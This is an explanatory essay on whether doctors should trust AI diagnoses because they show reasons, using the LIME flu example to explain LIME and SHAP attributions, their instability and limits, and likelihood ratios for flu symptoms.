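# Should a doctor trust an AI diagnosis because it shows its reasons? The flu example and explanation in medicine

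## What is the flu example, and what does it claim?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that has learned from past cases to predict something from a patient's data, such as whether the patient has influenza. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from the data to the prediction. Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to make up for this, often by showing which parts of the data counted for or against a prediction. Many of the field's examples come from medicine because a doctor who acts on a wrong prediction can harm a patient.

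A small picture has become a common way to introduce the idea. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used it as the first figure in *Why Should I Trust You?* to present their program LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains single predictions by any classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. It has well-known problems of accuracy and stability, but *Which LIME Should I Trust?* (2025), a survey of the method and its many variants, still ranks it among the most prominent of its type.

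### The picture

A model receives five facts about a patient: sneeze, weight, headache, no fatigue, and age. It predicts flu. LIME then displays three of these facts, with sneeze and headache in green because they contributed to the prediction and "no fatigue" in red because it is evidence against it. This kind of display, which marks the symptoms, words or image regions that counted for or against a prediction, is called a highlight. LIME determines what to mark by altering the patient's data many times and recording how the prediction changes. According to the caption, a doctor who sees the display "can make an informed decision about whether to trust the model's prediction".

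Ribeiro and colleagues use the picture to argue that people usually know something about the field they work in, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. If the highlight had shown body weight as the main reason for predicting flu, a doctor would have had grounds to object. A doctor who saw only the word "flu" could object only to the conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues say the explanations must be "faithful and intelligible", and they think intelligible explanations clearly leave a doctor much better placed to decide. The picture is an illustration, and they did not test the idea on clinicians. They ran their experiments on text and photographs and left medical uses for future work.

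The paper cites earlier research in which explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations and the output of other automated systems. But a doctor who accepts more predictions has not necessarily become better at telling good ones from bad ones, which is the skill that protects patients.

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is deployed. In a hospital, different people will often make these decisions. The doctor decides whether to treat a patient for flu, while a committee may have decided months earlier whether the software should run on the wards. Ribeiro and colleagues propose giving the doctor an explanation of the one prediction, and the committee a set of predictions with explanations, chosen to represent how the model behaves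 across many cases. The committee would read these alongside the usual accuracy figures.

One kind of trust can be justified without the other. A model that is right about 95 patients in 100 may well be worth using on the ward, but it is still wrong about the other five, and the doctor cannot tell from the overall figure whether today's patient is one of them. Conversely, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss but whose errors cluster in particular types of case. If an explanation exposes the pattern, a user can rely on the model where it tends to be right and ignore it elsewhere, even though its accuracy has not changed. On their account, trusting a model to be correct amounts to knowing what distinguishes the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

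The flu example covers one patient, so it concerns whether to trust a single prediction. But *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a popular O'Reilly article by the same three researchers, says the doctor is "now empowered to trust the model—or not", which is a much larger decision to base on one set of highlighted symptoms. The same article gives a reason to be cautious when it says that the three symptoms may describe how the model behaves for patients like this one, but probably not for all patients.

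### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if its calculation is too complicated for any human to understand or if a company keeps it secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

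The alternative is an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In medicine, the familiar kind is a short points score. A made-up score for flu might give two points for fever, one for cough and one for contact with a known case, and predict flu at three points or more. A doctor who disagrees with the result can find the line responsible and dispute it.

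LIME instead produces a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure generates after the prediction without looking inside the model. Rudin describes such an explanation as a second model that imitates the first, and argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may have no way of knowing when. Ribeiro and colleagues accept much of this. They say that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

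Rudin warns that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works rather than how the world works. Green on the word "headache" means that the headache pushed this model's output towards flu. It doesn't show whether headache is good evidence of flu in patients.

### Three claims in one picture

For the highlight to help the doctor in the way the caption promises, three things have to hold.

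- The highlight is faithful. Sneeze, headache and the absence of fatigue really are what moved this model's output for this patient.
- The doctor can judge the highlight from medical knowledge, and can tell a sound reason for diagnosing flu from an unsound one.
- The doctor's judgment tracks whether the prediction is right. Predictions with sound-looking reasons turn out to be correct more often than predictions with odd-looking ones.

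Any of these, including faithfulness, can fail while the others hold. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, distinguishes a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, from a plausible one, which convinces people. An explanation can be either without being the other, and the paper suggests that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Almost anybody would accept sneezing and headache as reasonable grounds for diagnosing flu, so the example is plausible whatever the model did. Faithfulness is harder to check because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

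A doctor has some basis for judging the symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's public flu page lists headaches and fatigue among the usual symptoms, so green for headache and red for "no fatigue" both make sense. Sneezing is not on the list, though a runny or stuffy nose is. Fever and cough are at the top of the list, but neither is among the model's five inputs. An attentive doctor might find their absence more worrying than anything in the highlight.

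The picture gives the least information about whether a sensible reason leads to a correct prediction. The same CDC page warns that symptoms alone can make it very difficult to tell flu from other respiratory infections, so a patient with some other virus could easily get the same green and red labels. Otjacques (2017) reprints the figure in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* and suggests that a doctor will probably trust the prediction if the explanation agrees with their expertise and experience. That seems a fair guess about how doctors behave, but it doesn't establish whether they would be right to trust the prediction.

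Researchers in medical AI now routinely draw these distinctions. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) list five separate properties: the model's predictive performance, the physiological plausibility of its explanations, the faithfulness of those explanations, the user's comprehension and the patient's benefit. They caution that evidence for one cannot replace evidence for another.

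### Warranted trust and over-reliance

Trust is an attitude of the doctor, while trustworthiness is a property of the model, and either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the model is for the case at hand. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues put this in causal terms. Suppose an experimenter damaged the model so that it predicted badly. If the doctor's trust then fell, it had depended on the model's quality. If it didn't change, something else had produced it, such as a polished screen design, to use their example. If the damaged model produced strange highlights, doctors would have a chance to notice the problem. If it still highlighted sneeze and headache in green, the highlights would sustain trust regardless of the model's quality, as the polished screen did.

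Jacovi, Miller and colleagues also describe two routes to warranted trust. People trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for her claims, and they trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The flu picture shows the model's reasons but not how often it has been right. For trust based on reasons to be warranted, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues require that the user understand the model's actual reasoning and that this reasoning match what the user already considers good reasoning. A doctor with mistaken ideas about flu could meet both conditions and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

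Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is following a model's advice when it is wrong. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes two forms. A doctor who treats a bacterial pneumonia as flu because the model predicted flu makes an error of commission. A doctor who orders no flu test because the model raised no alarm makes an error of omission. Sánchez (2026) describes a safer habit in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of doctors working with AI. The doctor forms hypotheses before looking at the model's output, treats the output as one piece of evidence, and checks any disagreement. Too little trust is also a problem, because a doctor who rejects a correct prediction loses whatever the model could have contributed.

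### When flu is a high-stakes diagnosis

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that in such decisions even one missed case or one false alarm could be too many. It adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where errors do little harm.

Flu can be either kind of problem, depending on the patient. According to *Clinical Signs and Symptoms of Influenza*, a CDC guide for health professionals, uncomplicated flu symptoms resolve within three to seven days for most people, although a cough can last more than two weeks. Suppose a healthy thirty-year-old at home has a cold and the model predicts flu. The patient rests and recovers, and the error does very little harm. Doctors also diagnose such patients reasonably well unaided. *Influenza A, Influenza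 B, and SARS-CoV-2 Similarities and Differences*, a review of diagnostic methods, cites studies in which clinical diagnosis was 80–90% accurate during flu outbreaks.

The same prediction could appear for a frail man of 84 on a hospital ward. The CDC guide warns that patients like him may have no fever and may instead show confusion or loss of appetite. Flu can lead to pneumonia, caused by the virus itself or by bacteria that follow it, and pneumonia can lead to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. CDC's *Underutilization of Flu Antivirals* recommends antiviral drugs as soon as possible for everyone in hospital with flu, so a doctor who wrongly dismisses the prediction delays treatment. But if the man is actually ill with bacterial pneumonia and not flu, a doctor who accepts the prediction may stop looking for the real cause.

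Even a correct prediction of flu can be dangerous if the doctor then stops looking for other diagnoses. *Respiratory and Nonrespiratory Diagnoses Associated With Influenza in Hospitalized Adults* covers more than 80,000 adults hospitalized with laboratory-confirmed flu. For almost half of them, a diagnosis of flu alone would have been incomplete, because they also had an acute diagnosis outside the respiratory system. Sepsis and acute kidney injury were among the most common.

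There is a case for giving doctors help with such patients. *Influenza in Adults Seeking Care at Seven European Emergency Departments* reports on 8,678 adults whom researchers swabbed for flu during the 2019–20 season, whatever their non-traumatic complaint. Laboratory tests confirmed flu in 494, but only 24.3% of those left the department with a flu diagnosis. Patients aged 65 and over were less likely to show the usual signs. A good model would therefore help most with patients whose symptoms are least informative, yet the picture highlights symptoms for the doctor to judge.

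The 84-year-old's doctor sees a prediction of flu, with two symptoms in green and one in red. Do the colours give the doctor good reason to trust the prediction, or do they only make it easier to believe?

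## How are the highlighted symptoms chosen?

A feature attribution method gives each input, such as a symptom, a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. The flu picture shows the symptoms with the largest numbers, with positive ones in green and negative ones in red. The two best-known methods in medical work are LIME and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both run the model on many altered versions of the patient's data and use its predictions to calculate one number per symptom.

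### LIME step by step

LIME represents the patient's record as a list of 1s and 0s, one for each symptom. A 1 keeps the symptom as the doctor recorded it, and a 0 removes it.

1. It turns off a random selection of switches, which produces an altered copy of the patient.
2. It runs the model on the copy and stores the predicted probability of flu.
3. It repeats this many times. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees.
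4. It gives each copy a closeness score, which is higher the more the copy resembles the real patient.
5. It fits a short linear formula to the stored probabilities, with a starting value and one weight for each symptom.
6. It displays the symptoms with the largest weights.

In mathematical form, LIME picks the formula g that makes a sum of two terms as small as possible:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

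Here x is the patient, f is the model, and g is a candidate formula from a family G of simple ones. The loss L measures how poorly g approximates f near the patient, and π_x defines what counts as near. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. LIME usually sets it to zero for formulas with up to K symptoms and to infinity for longer ones, so the list can never have more than K symptoms. Trying every set of K symptoms would take too long, so LIME chooses them with a standard shortcut called Lasso and then calculates their weights.

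The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Each altered copy appears twice, as a row of ones and zeros (z′) for the formula and as ordinary patient data (z) for the model. The bracket is the gap between the model's probability and the formula's. The closeness score π_x(z) decides how much that gap counts:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

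D is the distance between the patient and the copy. An unaltered copy has distance 0 and a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The width σ sets how fast it falls. With a small σ, only near-identical copies matter, and with a very large σ, all copies count almost equally.

### A worked example

This example uses three inputs from the flu picture (sneeze, headache and no fatigue) and leaves age and body weight unchanged. Switching each input on or off gives only eight copies, so a program can query the model on all of them without random sampling. The model's probabilities below are invented. The fifth column comes from a formula fitted to all eight copies, weighted equally.

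| Sneeze | Headache | No fatigue | Model | Formula | Model minus formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.125 | +0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.475 | −0.075 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.425 | −0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 | +0.075 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.775 | +0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.375 | −0.075 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.325 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.675 | +0.075 |

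When all the copies count equally, a symptom's weight is simply the model's average output with the symptom on, minus the average with it off. For sneeze that is 0.575 − 0.225 = 0.35. The same sum gives 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 for headache and 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10 for no fatigue. The fitted formula is therefore

probability of flu ≈ 0.125 + 0.35 × sneeze + 0.30 × headache − 0.10 × no fatigue.

A display based on these weights would have the same colours as the original picture.

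For the real patient, in the last row, the model gives 0.75 and the formula gives 0.675, which is fairly close. But the errors follow a pattern. The formula is too low when the patient has both sneeze and headache or neither, and too high when the patient has only one of them. In the model, sneezing alone raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.40, and headache alone raises it to 0.35. If the two effects simply added up, a patient with both would get 0.55, but the model gives 0.85. The extra 0.30 comes from the combination and is the largest single effect in the table. A formula with one weight per symptom has no separate weight for the combination, so fitting it adds half of the 0.30 to the weight for sneeze and half to the weight for headache. Someone who saw +0.35 beside "sneeze" would expect a sneeze to add that much in any patient, but it adds only 0.20 in a patient without a headache.

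Ordinary LIME would also give more influence to copies near the patient. Suppose each symptom switched off halves the closeness score, which happens if D² is the number of symptoms switched off and σ is about 1.2. The weights become +0.40, +0.35 and −0.10, and the formula now gives the patient 0.72, although the patient and the model haven't changed.

### Shapley values

SHAP takes its definition of a contribution from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way of sharing a payout among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models, with the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payout. Start from a record with every symptom off, switch the symptoms on one at a time, and note how much the output moves at each step. A symptom's Shapley value is its average step over every possible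 order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

F is the full set of symptoms, S is the group switched on before symptom i, and f(S) is the model's output with only that group on. Vertical bars mean the number of symptoms in a group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the symptoms in which exactly the group S comes before i.

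Three symptoms can be switched on in six orders. Sneeze comes first in two of them and raises the output by 0.20 each time. In another two it comes last and raises the output by 0.50 each time. In the remaining two it comes second, adding 0.50 after headache and 0.20 after no fatigue. The six increases total 2.10, so the average is 0.35. The same procedure gives 0.30 for headache and −0.10 for no fatigue. These are the same weights that the equally weighted formula gives. The three weights add up to 0.55, the difference between the model's output with everything off (0.20) and its output for the patient (0.75).

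SHAP guarantees that total. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% where the average is 10%. SHAP might divide the five percentage points as +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. LIME does not guarantee the total, and with the halved closeness scores above, its three weights add up to 0.65. Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that assign one number to each input, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the numbers add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number does not fall when the model is changed so that the input matters more.

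The two methods agree in the table because its only combined effect involves two symptoms, and both methods split such an effect in half. They part company with larger combinations. If a model added 0.30 only when all three symptoms were present, each would have a Shapley value of 0.10 from that effect but a weight of only 0.075 in the equally weighted formula. With closeness scores in play the gap can widen further. A program can also obtain Shapley values by fitting a linear formula, a version called KernelSHAP, but it has to score the copies differently:

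$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

where M is the number of symptoms and k the number left on. The score is infinite for the patient and for the empty record, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at both ends. In between it is symmetrical, so a copy with one symptom left on counts as much as a copy with one symptom taken away. LIME's scores favour copies close to the patient. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this choice has a significant effect on how non-linear effects get divided among the inputs, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives several familiar attribution values from one fitting problem just by changing the scores. No further experiment on the flu model could show which division is right, because each scoring rule amounts to a different definition of "contribution".

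*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) also notes that LIME by default first divides continuous measurements such as temperature into bands, while KernelSHAP does not.

### How close the imitation can get

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models they could inspect directly. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews to use at most ten words for any one review, so that they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to models that use only a few features for each case. The researchers concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Doctors would mostly want explanations for these more complicated models. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that a simple explanation may completely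 hide the complex patterns that justify using a complex model.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) put LIME through a harder test, using artificial data with six regions and eight features. Three features decided the outcome within each region, and some features also separated the regions. The researchers ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region. In several regions, it repeatedly picked the features that separated the regions and missed the ones that mattered locally. When they made LIME draw its copies from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide, for a case in one of those regions, it found the right three. They could tell that the narrower setting was better because they had built the data and knew which features mattered, but a hospital has no such answers to check against.

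Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the formula reproduces. In the worked example, R² is 0.91 even though the formula leaves out the model's largest effect. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found that R² was also a poor warning of changes in LIME's weights, because it stayed essentially constant while they changed.

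### Different highlights on repeat runs

Thirty symptoms would allow more than a billion on-off combinations, so in practice both methods query a random sample. The table shows how the choice of sample can change the explanation. Suppose a program queries only four copies, and on its first run draws 000, 001, 100 and 110, with the symptoms in the table's order. The formula that fits these four gives sneeze 0.20 and headache 0.45. If a second run draws 010 instead of 100, the order of these two green symptoms reverses, with sneeze at 0.50 and headache at 0.15.

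Real programs use far more queries, but their explanations still vary from run to run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times on each case, keeping the trained model fixed. For a neural network trained on 45,000 consumer credit records, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On a small diabetes dataset, the same feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. The credit result may have occurred because several features had nearly equal SHAP values, so a tiny change was enough to reorder them. On the credit data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones.

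LIME is usually less steady than SHAP. Patel compared them on 120 people from US census records, using a model that predicted income from 12 inputs, and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. Patel also grouped people's ages into a few bands before the model received them, as a hospital's data team might. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but SHAP's number for age changed substantially for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, even though their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed under either method. These changes would matter little to a doctor who reads only the top three features, but they could mislead one who reads the sizes of the bars.

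The worst figures from hospital data come from an older paper, *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021). It explained a sepsis model that took 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 time points), using 1,000 altered copies per run. The explanation was repeated 20 times for each of two patients. Pairs of runs agreed on the most important input 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. For a breast cancer model with 30 inputs, pairs agreed 61% of the time, and they differed only in which of the same two measurements came first. Zhou and colleagues also wrote a version of LIME that keeps adding copies until a statistical test indicates that the choice of inputs has settled. With up to 100,000 copies for the sepsis model, every run gave the same leading input.

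So sampling noise depends largely on computing time. It would hardly arise for the flu picture, since five on-off inputs have only 32 combinations. But a stable highlight can still be wrong. SHAP fills in missing values from past cases, called background data. Hwang and colleagues got much steadier results by condensing these cases into a few clusters. On the credit data, however, in 78% to 90% of comparisons, the top three features then differed substantially from those obtained with the full background data.

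### Symptoms that come together

More computing does not help with correlated symptoms. Fever and chills tend to occur in the same patients, so a model can predict equally well from fever, chills, or a mixture of the two. Its training determines which it uses, and the explanation highlights the symptoms accordingly.

Carriero and colleagues show the effect in simulated patients, in whom smoking causes high blood pressure, which in turn causes kidney disease. They trained a model on 20,000 cases, and it separated sick from healthy patients reasonably well. SHAP ranked smoking last of the four inputs, because blood pressure already gave the model nearly all the information that smoking could provide. The ranking describes the model fairly but is a poor guide to kidney disease, which limits what a doctor may conclude from a faithful highlight.

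A symptom can also count towards a diagnosis in one model and against it in another. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained four kinds of model on data from 1,500 people to recognise those who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but for the same person, LIME counted alcohol consumption towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, kept the type of model fixed and changed the training patients instead. Using records from British general practices, they varied the share of lung cancer patients from half down to 0.6%, and the LIME and SHAP explanations for the same 100 test patients changed with it. The explanations should change somewhat, since retraining produces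 a different model with different reasons. Still, a hospital that retrained its flu model after a winter with few flu cases might find new symptoms highlighted in green for patients whose diagnosis had not changed.

Correlation causes a second problem inside the methods themselves. When KernelSHAP switches a symptom off, it normally fills the gap with a value from other patients, ignoring the symptoms still switched on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this to an assumption that the inputs are independent. The resulting record can combine a temperature of 39.5 °C with "no fever". The model's training data included no such patient, so its output is close to arbitrary, but it goes into the average like any other. A program could instead use only values that fit the rest of the record. Chills might then get credit even if the model uses only temperature, because chills help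 to predict temperature. Patel reports the view that the two approaches answer different questions, one about the model and one about the data, and that neither is right for every purpose.

Some researchers check one method against the other. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compares the top five features from LIME with the top five from SHAP, and treats agreement as stronger evidence than either method alone. Agreement helps rule out a sampling fluke, but it is weaker evidence that the features reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, because both methods test the model on the same sort of unrealistic patient.

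### What "off" means

Switching off "sneeze" is easy to picture as a patient who isn't sneezing, but "no fatigue" is already an absence, so switching it off could mean that the patient is tired, that nobody recorded an answer, or that the program has substituted someone else's answer.

The worked example switched "no fatigue" off by replacing it with "fatigue". A rested patient has a flu probability 0.10 lower than a tired one, so the weight is −0.10. Suppose SHAP instead draws the replacement from past patients, six in ten of whom were not tired. Six times in ten, the replacement is "no fatigue" again and the probability doesn't change. The symptom's value therefore shrinks to four-tenths of −0.10, or −0.04, and the symptom might drop out of a short display. The entry could also be left blank. If doctors at this hospital tend to ask about fatigue only when a patient looks ill, the model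 may have learned to treat a blank as a sign of good health, and the number beside "no fatigue" would partly reflect the doctors' habits.

Hwang and colleagues call the treatment of absent features a modelling decision, not merely a technical approximation. The flu picture does not show how its makers treated them.

### Free text and images

Many symptoms appear only in written notes, where LIME switches single words on and off. Switching off "no" in "no fatigue" reverses the meaning. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, tried LIME on a language-processing model that used hospital discharge summaries to predict whether patients with kidney stones would have a long stay. Across 20 summaries, LIME's highest-ranked words included "no", "and" and "Your", along with stray underscores. LIME also split terms such as "chronic kidney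 disease" into separate words.

LIME did find words in these notes that mattered to the model. When the researchers deleted the top one or two, the model's confidence fell sharply, far more than when they deleted words at random. Deletions after the third or fourth word made little difference, so most of the words in a ten-word highlight had little effect on the prediction. The researchers also examined the kind of altered copies LIME uses to fit its formula, starting from an invented note about a woman with chest pain. Of 500 copies with words missing, 86 (17.2%) still got a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One of these scored 0.778 even though it had lost the word "chest", the breathlessness and most of the treatment plan.

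An X-ray or scan has far too many pixels to switch one by one, so LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random sets of patches, fits the same kind of formula and shows the patches with the largest positive weights. If one patch covers half a lung, the result cannot show which part of it mattered. Other heat maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, use the inside of a neural network. They calculate how strongly the score for a diagnosis responds to activity in a late layer of the network, and show the result as colours over the image. Image explanations vary too. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this for LIME by keeping the patches fixed and checking whether repeated runs rank them in the same order. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LIME coloured the patches differently from one run to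 the next. They also cite work on neural networks in which two images that looked the same to people, and received the same label, produced very different explanations.

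## What can a doctor infer from a sensible-looking highlight?

Suppose the highlight is perfectly faithful and the doctor finds its colours sensible. How much more confident should the doctor be that the patient has flu?

The highlight shows the doctor that the model gave weight to the headache, but not that the weight was right. It adds no facts about the patient, since the doctor already knew about the headache, and it can't reveal a symptom that the model never received, such as fever or cough.

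A doctor may also count the same evidence twice, by suspecting flu because of the headache and then becoming more confident because the model relied on the headache too.

A sensible highlight could still be useful evidence if right predictions come with sensible reasons more often than wrong predictions do.

### How far a plausible highlight moves the odds

Doctors already have a tool for this kind of question. A likelihood ratio is how much more often a finding occurs when a claim is true than when it is false. Here the claim is that the prediction is right, and the finding is a highlight that the doctor considers plausible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

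$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{plausible})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The left side is the odds that the prediction is right once the doctor has seen a plausible highlight. The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it. If a model's flu predictions are right 80% of the time, the odds before seeing it are 4 to 1.

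The table gives illustrative figures for 1,000 flu predictions from such a model. In both columns, plausible highlights accompany 95% of the right predictions. They also accompany 85% of the wrong predictions in the first column, but only 40% in the second.

| | 85% of wrong predictions look plausible | 40% of wrong predictions look plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible highlight, prediction right | 760 | 760 |
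| Plausible highlight, prediction wrong | 170 | 80 |
| Confidence after a plausible highlight | 82% | 90% |
| Implausible highlight, prediction right | 40 | 40 |
| Implausible highlight, prediction wrong | 30 | 120 |
| Confidence after an implausible highlight | 57% | 25% |

In the first column, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so a plausible highlight raises the probability that the diagnosis is right by about two percentage points. In the second column, the ratio is about 2.4 and the increase is about ten points. The highlight could look the same to the doctor in both cases, so somebody would have to check how often the model's past mistakes came with sensible-looking reasons to know which column applies.

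### Why wrong flu predictions usually look sensible

For flu, the first column is probably closer to the truth. A model predicts flu when the patient's data resemble the flu cases it learned from, so most people whom a reasonable model wrongly labels as having flu will have a flu-like illness from another virus. Liu and Yu (2026) note in *Diagnostic accuracy of rapid integrated molecular testing for major respiratory viral infections* that these viruses commonly share symptoms such as fever, cough, runny nose and sore throat.

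In a study of healthcare workers in Peru, *Evaluation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Case Definitions*, runny nose, fever and cough were associated with both flu and COVID-19. Sneezing occurred in 75% of all illness episodes. Sneezing and headache, the two symptoms shown in green in the picture, were associated with COVID-19 but not with flu.

The same study tested several standard definitions of influenza-like illness, which health agencies use to track outbreaks. These definitions are about as transparent as diagnostic rules can be, and everyone who meets one does so for a medically sensible reason. Only 13% of the episodes that met a definition were flu. Flu caused a small share of the illnesses in this group, which keeps the figure low. But the reasons were just as plausible for the other 87%, so their plausibility had a likelihood ratio of 1 in the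 formula and could not help anyone tell the two groups apart.

A wrong prediction will get a strange highlight mainly when the model has relied on something medically irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. An ID number at the top of a list of reasons for flu would alarm any doctor, but experiments are needed to show whether highlights reliably expose such faults in practice. If developers remove these faults, the remaining errors will mostly come from symptoms shared by different illnesses. So a plausible highlight may become less informative as the model gets better.

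### What sneezing and headache are worth

The doctor can also check the picture against clinical research, which rates symptoms by their likelihood ratios. A ratio above 1 makes flu more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the likelihood. *Does this patient have influenza?* (Call, Vollenweider and colleagues, 2005) pooled six studies with 7,105 patients. The table takes the paper's figures for all ages from Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018) and those for people aged 60 and over from Eskin and Levy's *Does This Patient Have Influenza?* (2007). Malaise, a general feeling of being unwell, is the closest entry to fatigue. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically compatible with no effect.

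| Finding | All ages, present | All ages, absent | 60 and over, present | 60 and over, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1.8 | 0.40 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Cough | 1.1 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Headache | 1.2* | 0.70* | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Malaise | 0.98* | 1.1* | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Sneezing | 1.2* | 0.87* | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Fever, cough and sudden onset | 2.0 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 0.8 |

In studies of patients of all ages, sneezing and headache are at most very slight evidence for flu. In people aged 60 and over, headache is modest evidence for flu, and the absence of malaise is modest evidence against it. Sneezing is evidence against flu in this group, with a likelihood ratio of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.92).

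If 30% of patients like the 84-year-old man on the hospital ward have flu at this time of year, his symptoms lower his probability of flu to about 19%. This comes from multiplying the odds by 0.47 for sneezing, 1.9 for headache and 0.6 for the absence of fatigue, which treats the three findings as independent, though that is only roughly true. With the all-ages figures, sneezing and headache would raise a patient's probability from 30% to about 38%. The picture's colours would look equally sensible for both patients, but the 84-year-old's symptoms taken together are evidence against flu.

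The evidence on sneezing is limited, though. Eskin and Levy explain that the two studies of older people enrolled healthy volunteers and waited for some to fall ill, whereas the other four enrolled younger patients who already had symptoms suggestive of flu, including fever. Fever can't distinguish flu from other illnesses well among patients selected partly for having a fever. Some of the difference between the two halves of the table may therefore come from how the researchers recruited patients rather than from age.

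Findings on sneezing also differ across other studies. In *Predictors of influenza among older adults in the emergency department*, patients with at least one of sore throat, runny or stuffy nose, or sneezing had 3.5 times the odds of flu, but this result doesn't isolate the contribution of sneezing. *Prevalence and associated factors of influenza A virus infection*, an Ethiopian study, cites work from Taiwan in which sneezing was a significant predictor of flu, and suggests that the value of symptoms varies between populations. I think sneezing is slight evidence for flu in younger adults, but in older adults it is unclear whether it makes flu more or less likely.

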